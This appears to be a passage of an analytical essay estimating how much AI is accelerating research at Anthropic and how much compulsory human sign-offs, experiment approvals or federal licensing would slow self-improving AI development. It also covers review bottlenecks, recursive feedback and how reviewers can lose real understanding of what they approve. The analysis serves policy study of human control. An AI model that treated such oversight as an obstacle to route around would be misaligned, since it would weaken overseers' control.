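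The two figures also cover different periods. The figure of 12 describes the newest internal model in October, while 1.9 describes progress over a whole year, most of which Anthropic made with weaker models. In April its engineers had reported a fourfold gain. If 4 was typical of the year, a doubled pace implies a serial share of 33%, which would limit the overall speedup to 3. The baselines also differ, since staff compared themselves with having no AI and METR compared the company with a period when it already had some AI.

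Growing compute complicates the comparison further. Davidson and Houlden assumed that about half of AI progress comes from software and the rest from growing compute. If compute kept contributing at its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. The factor of 12 would then imply a serial share of 27% in software research. The 45% figure combines research that AI can speed up with hardware growth, which AI has hardly affected yet.

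Even if the 45% serial share is correct, it does not measure human steps alone, because it also includes training runs and waits for chips. The polls asked people about their own work. If a researcher's whole job goes 12 times as fast, her decisions do too, so the remaining delay must come from outside her job. It could come from a colleague who has not read her results, or from an experiment that takes a week no matter who designed it.

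Cunningham and colleagues calculated that Claude Opus 4.8 would have needed a gain of about twelve, coincidentally the same number, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The required gain rises with every point on the index, and the newest models score higher, so they have probably not met the condition even if the self-reports are right.

### Eight times as much code

The amount of code merged is a better record of productivity than people's opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, Kwa used this figure to estimate how much coding agents increase a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, every model he tried showed that agents more than doubled output.

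The model of a researcher who divides the day between coding and everything else shows why an increase in code is informative. Suppose coding originally took half the day, and agents now make it a times faster. The researcher's total output rises by a factor U, and the amount of code by a factor C:

U = [½ a^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1/(σ − 1))

C = a^σ U^(1 − σ)

If σ is 0, C equals U. Each unit of research then needs a fixed amount of code, so useful code can rise eightfold only if research output does too. But output can at most double while the other half of the day's work goes no faster, so an eightfold rise in useful code is impossible at σ = 0. Researchers must therefore be using more code per unit of research than before, which means code is replacing some of the other work.

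The table sets C to 8 and calculates the rest. These are illustrations of the reasoning, not Kwa's own figures.

| σ between coding and other work | How much faster coding must have become | Uplift in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 115 times | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 |

The amount of code is useful here because the uplift it implies hardly depends on σ. When σ is low, agents must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and the extra speed makes up for the poorer substitution. To determine σ, one also needs to know how much faster coding has become. If it is 23 times faster, σ is 0.5, and if it is 8 times faster, σ is 1.

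Two assumptions affect the uplift more than σ does. If coding took only a quarter of the day before agents were introduced, the uplift at σ = 1 falls from 2.8 to 1.7. If agents need twice as many lines as people to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the uplift falls to 2. If they need four times as many, it falls to 1.4. A company that merges more code because code has become easier to produce may also be merging much that it could do without.

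Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as his own opinion. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His estimate is for individual researchers, so it is compatible with a smaller speedup for the company. With an uplift of 2.8 instead of 12, a doubling of the company's pace would imply a serial share of 22% and a maximum speedup of about 4.5 times.

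### Who reads the code?

The amount of code each engineer merged per day at Anthropic stayed level for four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. Anthropic links both increases to the models' new abilities.

Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, which the arithmetic of reviewing code helps explain. Writing code faster does not automatically make reading it faster. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day checking colleagues' code would need a full eight-hour day to check eight times as much at the same speed. An estimate of h based on the old way of working would have treated that hour as minor. But review time grows with the amount of code, so review behaves like the human steps in Liang's model rather than Gustafson's fixed serial work.

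Automatic tests relieve reviewers of some of this work, but evidence from early 2026 suggests that they don't yet replace reviewers. METR examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. METR's *Notes* reports that all the changes passed the benchmark's tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. At that rate, a reviewer has to read about two changes for every one accepted, though better agents would reduce that number.

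In software development more widely, too, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. In Amdahl's formula, a 2.8-fold increase in coding and a 1.3-fold increase in releases imply a serial share of 64%, so even instant coding would raise releases by at most 56%.

As with Anthropic's 45%, the calculation doesn't show which step is slow. It could be review, testing, or a lack of ideas worth building. Developers might also put more into each release, in which case the number of releases would understate their gains. The 180% figure is the upper end of the increase in coding, and a smaller increase would lower the implied serial share.

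At Anthropic, an eightfold rise in code accompanied a doubling in the rate of progress on benchmarks, with AI responsible for perhaps four fifths of the increase. In both cases, the final output rose by much less than the amount of code. But a research company can use extra code to run more experiments, while a software firm may have few uses for features its customers did not ask for.

### Were the sceptics wrong?

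Before METR's assessment, one could accept that AI made researchers more productive and still doubt that it had made progress much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd did not think Anthropic's researchers had become productive enough to advance three times as fast. He found other explanations more plausible, including a single jump in model size. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward this way once, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate.

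METR's findings count against Todd's explanation as an account of the whole year. If one large model had caused the jump, growth should have returned to its old rate afterwards. Instead, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, which it has not released, and including the newest models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. As thezvi points out, the published models alone would still fit a single step at Mythos. METR is also confident that training compute did not grow unusually fast, which is further evidence against Todd's explanation, but the data behind this are not public.

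A more moderate sceptic would have to revise their view less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose argument about the milestones persuaded Newman, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR itself considers 1.3 possible. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, and some of METR's alternative analyses give less than 1.3.

METR also lists reasons why its central estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and real-world usefulness may be growing more slowly. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its present pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, for example if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress again.

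Sceptics can no longer easily claim that faster coding has had no visible effect on progress. The remaining disagreement is whether the gain will grow. thezvi argues that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 if the trend in the company's index continues.

Under Amdahl's law, a larger gain requires the serial share to fall. With an uplift of 12, reducing that share from 45% to 20% would raise the speedup from 2 to 3.75. No further increase in uplift could achieve this at the old share. A rise in Anthropic's index would not prove that the serial share had fallen, because the index could reach 100% with a person still supervising every task.

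## How much speed would a compulsory human sign-off cost?

Suppose a rule adds a sign-off to every research cycle, and all other work stops until someone has signed. If the original cycle took time T, the sign-off takes mT, where m is its length as a fraction of that cycle. A developer that would otherwise run S times faster gets through everything else in T/S. With the sign-off its cycle takes T/S + mT, so its speedup is

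T / (T/S + mT) = S / (1 + mS)

A rival without the rule runs S times faster than before, making it 1 + mS times as fast as the developer. As S grows, the developer's speedup approaches 1/m, which is Amdahl's limit when the sign-off is the only step that isn't sped up.

In the table, a cycle lasts 26 weeks and a sign-off takes one week, so m is 1/26. The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

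| Speedup without the sign-off | Cycle without it | Cycle with it | Speedup with it | Rival ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 weeks | 14 weeks | 1.86 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.6 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 7.2 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.26 weeks | 1.26 weeks | 20.6 | 4.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 week | 26 | No limit |

The same week reduces speed by 7% in the first row and by 79% in the third, where all the other work takes less than two days. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic came entirely from faster cycles, the company would be in the first row. A rule that only made an existing approval compulsory would not slow the company until it would otherwise have shortened or dropped that approval.

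Each sign-off delays the developer by one week, however fast the rest of the work goes, so a developer that needs ten more models to reach some goal gets there ten weeks later. Few people would notice that delay at a speedup of 2, because the ten models would have taken two and a half years without it. At a speedup of 100 they would have taken 18 days, so the sign-offs would make the work take almost five times as long.

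### When other steps are already slow

If 13 of the original 26 weeks go on a training run that nothing can shorten, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the cycle takes 13 weeks and the speedup is 2. Adding the one-week sign-off makes the cycle 14 weeks and reduces the speedup to 1.86. If AI could make all 26 weeks of work instantaneous, the same sign-off would reduce an unlimited speedup to 26.

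If the sign-off has a serial share of m and the other slow steps have a serial share of h, the sign-off lowers the limit on speedup from 1/h to 1/(h + m). With a four-week training run, the limit falls by a fifth, from 6.5 to 5.2. With a one-week run, it falls by half, from 26 to 13. The same sign-off could therefore reduce the limit by a larger fraction as companies shorten their training runs.

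A forecaster therefore cannot consistently expect both that slow steps will keep research from going much faster and that a short sign-off will slow it down a lot. If AI research never goes more than five times as fast, a sign-off of one week in 26 would reduce that speed by at most 16%. The sign-off halves the speed only when S reaches 26, which requires nearly all the other delays to be gone.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, but if he is right, feedback alone will not shorten the research cycle so much that a week-long sign-off takes up most of it. People who expect research to become hundreds of times faster have much more reason to object to the sign-off.

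The argument depends on the sign-off being short. A 13-week approval would completely cancel a speedup of 2, so someone who expects strong bottlenecks can reasonably object to a slow regulator. The argument also assumes that the forecaster is fairly sure of the speedup. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a speedup of 2 and a 10% chance to a speedup of 100 can expect strong bottlenecks and still worry about the sign-off, because nearly all of the expected loss of speed comes from the unlikely case.

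### How often people have to sign

The delay also depends on what people have to approve. The next table compares three rules for the same 26-week cycle. The first requires a one-week sign-off on each training run, with one run per cycle. The second requires one working day for approval of each round of experiments. The cycle has 20 rounds that must happen in order, so this adds four weeks. The third reserves 1% of all research decisions for people, who take as long to make them as they used to, which comes to about a quarter of a week in total.

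| Rule | S = 2 becomes | S = 10 becomes | S = 100 becomes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every training run | 1.86 | 7.2 | 20.6 | 26 |
| Sign-off on every round of experiments | 1.53 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| People make 1% of decisions | 1.96 | 9.1 | 50 | 100 |

The value of σ affects neither the board's five-day wait nor the time a sign-off on a training run takes. But if σ is high enough for extra AI labour to make up for a shortage of runs, the company can get a better model from each approval.

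Overlapping the sign-off with other work matters more here. If the company could continue all its other work during the sign-off, and had only one sign-off under way at a time, each cycle would take as long as the slower of the sign-off and the other work. Speedups of 2 and 10 would be unchanged, and a speedup of 100 would fall to 26. Work that depends on the decision would still have to wait, and at high speeds the company would have little else to do in the meantime. At a speedup of 100, it would have only a quarter of a week's work to do during a week-long sign-off.

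If every experiment needs a sign-off, the total wait depends on how many experiments must run one after another. A company could reduce that number by running experiments in larger batches. In the earlier search for a training setting, two rounds of 1,023 tests each gave the same answer as 20 tests in sequence. If each approval takes a day, the larger batches save 18 days but need about 100 times as many tests, so they make sense only for a company with spare chips.

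AI labour could also replace some experiments. How many depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is uncertain. If σ is close to 0, the company needs every experiment and has to wait for every approval.

Reviewing each experiment adds waiting time and takes labour. At ten minutes each, 2,000 experiments take one reviewer more than eight working weeks. Eight reviewers could finish in about one week. But if cheap AI labour leads the company to run ten times as many experiments, it needs ten times as many reviewers to keep up.

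In the table, the 1% rule appears to slow research only slightly, and today it wouldn't slow it at all, because people still make far more than 1% of the decisions. The rule would slow research more as the number of decisions grows. If each cycle involved ten times as many decisions, the same staff would need 2.6 weeks for the human part instead of a quarter of a week, while a sign-off on a training run could still take one week. In Tadepalli's model, a permanent human share also eventually makes growth slow down unless the staff grows too.

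In that model, the 1% rule slows research much less when σ is higher, but only if the reserved decisions are ordinary research choices rather than permissions. The rule also slows research far less if people can review decisions after AI has acted on them.

### A slower loop or a weaker one

The cycle formula does not account for whether improvements in AI lead to further improvements, which a human step could also affect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a way to separate the human step's effects. In its model, better AI makes later research more productive, but only after a delay τ, the time it takes for an improvement to reach researchers as a better system they can use.

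Three other quantities determine whether the feedback grows. G is how much a unit of added capability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. D is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev, who uses different letters for G and D, combines them into a reproduction number:

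N = χG / D

N works like the reproduction number of an infection. Each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if N is above 1, and its effect fades if N is below 1.

The delay τ does not appear in N, so a delay alone cannot turn growing feedback into fading feedback. It does limit how fast the feedback can grow. When research is otherwise very fast, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate of

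ln N / τ

which means that it multiplies by N once in every delay. Suppose N is 2 and the delay is 26 weeks. The effect doubles every 26 weeks, and a one-week sign-off makes that 27. If faster research had already cut the delay to 0.26 weeks, the same sign-off would raise it to 1.26 weeks, and the growth rate would fall by a factor of 4.85. This is the same 1 + mS as in the cycle formula. When researchers work more slowly, the growth rate depends less on the delay.

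Requiring human review can also weaken the feedback loop itself. Burtsev lists human review among the bottlenecks that can tighten as research speeds up, which would lower χ. Suppose N is 1.6, and AI systems propose twice as many improvements as reviewers have time to read. If the company discards the rest, χ halves, N falls to 0.8, and the feedback fades, even if each review takes only a minute. So a limit on how many changes people can approve may stop self-amplifying progress, whereas a waiting period would only slow it.

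However, Burtsev notes that a system can have a high χ with many people involved, as long as they evaluate AI's contributions and put them to use efficiently. A reviewer who rejects bad changes might even raise χ by keeping faults out of the next model.

His simulations also show that AI can advance from one threshold to the next in less time than the delay. With a half-year delay and the strongest feedback he tried, AI went from his threshold for general intelligence to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. This was possible because improvements from before the first threshold were still taking effect, and research continued in the meantime. The rule in the cycle formula is a much stronger constraint because research stops until someone signs.

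Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate different patterns of growth, and he says that no one has directly measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The distinction between delay and strength does not depend on these settings, so a government that wants to keep progress from accelerating by itself, and not just slow it, would need more than a fixed waiting period.

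### Where people should stay

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever a machine can measure the result. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes how he spent months adjusting the training of GPT-2, an early language model, by hand, then left an AI agent to work on it for one night. The agent found improvements he had missed, including settings that affected one another. He thinks researchers at the big AI companies trust their intuition too much.

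Requiring a sign-off on every experiment would greatly slow work like this. Suppose each test takes five minutes and a person needs another five to approve the next one. An agent working alone can run 288 tests a day, but only 48 if it needs approval from a person who is on duty for eight hours. The approval adds little, because the test score already shows whether the change helped.

Karpathy does not extend the argument to all research. He expects AI's progress in coding and other easily checked work to carry over poorly to areas that are harder to measure, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

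Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more concerned with what people would lose by leaving. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the text of his keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He compares researchers to a ship's crew, who still had to steer after engines replaced rowers, and steering became a specialised job. His main example from research is peer review. He argues that if AI systems decided which papers were good, researchers would "give up control over the direction of progress to AI systems themselves". He also considers human understanding part of the purpose of science rather than a source of friction.

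Narayanan can consistently hold that a compulsory sign-off would slow work down only a little. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can answer for. AI speeds up only the building, which he puts at perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's formula, even instant building would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. If the cycle originally took 26 weeks, a one-week sign-off would lower that speedup to 1.42 times. He and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had earlier discussed his view that the outside world slows AI development, since some systems have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their failures (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*).

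But Narayanan's case for control does not depend on the delay being small. If research did go 100 times faster, people would have far less time to notice that it was going in a bad direction, so steering would matter more just when it slowed research the most. He would presumably still want people to steer, and would have to accept a large loss of speed.

Narayanan and Karpathy agree more than their slogans suggest. Both expect AI to take over tasks whose results a machine can check. Narayanan calls a system that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic search for good settings. A company could follow both by letting agents run such searches alone while people chose the goal and approved the training of each successor. The two would still disagree about how closely to watch the agents. Karpathy recommends not being there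 to prompt the next step, while Narayanan warns that prompting an agent and leaving it to work unseen leads to a gradual loss of control.

A signature gives people control only if they understand what they are signing. Suppose a reviewer has a week and can read a fifth of the results behind a new model. If the next model rests on ten times as many results, the reviewer can read only a fiftieth of them in a week. The sign-off then takes less time relative to the amount of research, but the reviewer knows about a smaller share of what they are approving. To cover the same fraction as before, the company would need ten weeks or ten times as many reviewers, or it would have to trust AI systems to summarise the results.

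### Losing ground to rivals

Developers worry that a rival without the rule will overtake them. In a paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite competitive pressure as a reason to prepare ways of checking that everyone keeps to an agreed pace. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The scale of the computing infrastructure would make a slowdown hard to monitor and enforce, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

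How soon a rival catches up depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a developer starts 17 weeks ahead of an equally fast rival, and only the developer has to wait a week for sign-off on each new model. The rival catches up after 17 sign-offs, whatever the speed of research. That takes more than four and a half years at a speedup of 2 and 21 weeks at a speedup of 100. Seventeen weeks is a realistic lead over some competitors, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly released models are four months behind the best closed ones.

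A lead measured in generations of models disappears much faster. If the rival is one generation behind, the lead is 13 weeks at a speedup of 2, enough for 13 sign-offs. At a speedup of 10 the lead is only 2.6 weeks, so the rival catches up during the third sign-off, and at a speedup of 100 it catches up during the first. The fear that rivals will catch up is therefore well founded if research becomes very fast, but much less so at the speeds measured so far.

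A rule that applied to every developer in a country could put them all behind foreign competitors, though it would not put any of them behind the others. It might also fail to stop self-amplifying progress. When Burtsev extends his model to several developers that learn from one another, the group can pass the threshold even if no developer would alone. In that model, if one unregulated developer's reproduction number is above 1, no restriction on the others can bring the group below the threshold.

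In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because he thinks current policy debates neglect economic growth, national security and competition with other countries. He also argues that companies need capable AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems. A compulsory sign-off is compatible with both positions if the signers have the time and authority to refuse.

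### Proposals for required approval

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would give the US government the job of approving advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems were deployed. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that companies would need authorisation both to develop and to distribute such models.

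These requirements would affect the research cycle differently. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that developers would need a federal charter, which a company would not have to obtain again for every model. Approval before public release would delay customers' access and the company's revenue, but Chan and colleagues note that companies use new models internally first, so a company could keep using a model for research while the public waited. If a company needed approval before training each model or using it internally, the wait would be part of the research cycle, and S/(1 + mS) would apply.

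The value of m would then depend on how busy the department was. Suppose it could review one model a week, and four developers each wanted to train new models 100 times as often as they once did. If each developer had its own one-week sign-off, it could train about 41 models a year. The shared department could approve only 52 a year, or 13 per developer. Since each developer originally trained two a year, sharing the department would reduce the speedup from 20.6 to 6.5. At a speedup of 2, the four would submit about 15 models a year in total, and the department could easily keep up.

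Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI". That would be far more restrictive than a sign-off, because it would remove the source of the speedup instead of adding a step to the cycle. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would similarly ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. How much it slowed research would depend mainly on how long the government took to create the safeguards.

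The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats then won the November elections. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill is gaining support, though moderate Democrats may not back it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. Audits that ran alongside the research would add no time to the research cycle unless the government intervened.

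Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. A limit of five times the normal pace would not slow progress at a speedup of 2, but would cut its speed by half at 10 and by 95% at 100. A one-week sign-off would slow progress more than this limit at a speedup of 2, but less at 10 and 100. Unlike the limit, the sign-off would also leave the developer free to make each model a bigger advance on the last.
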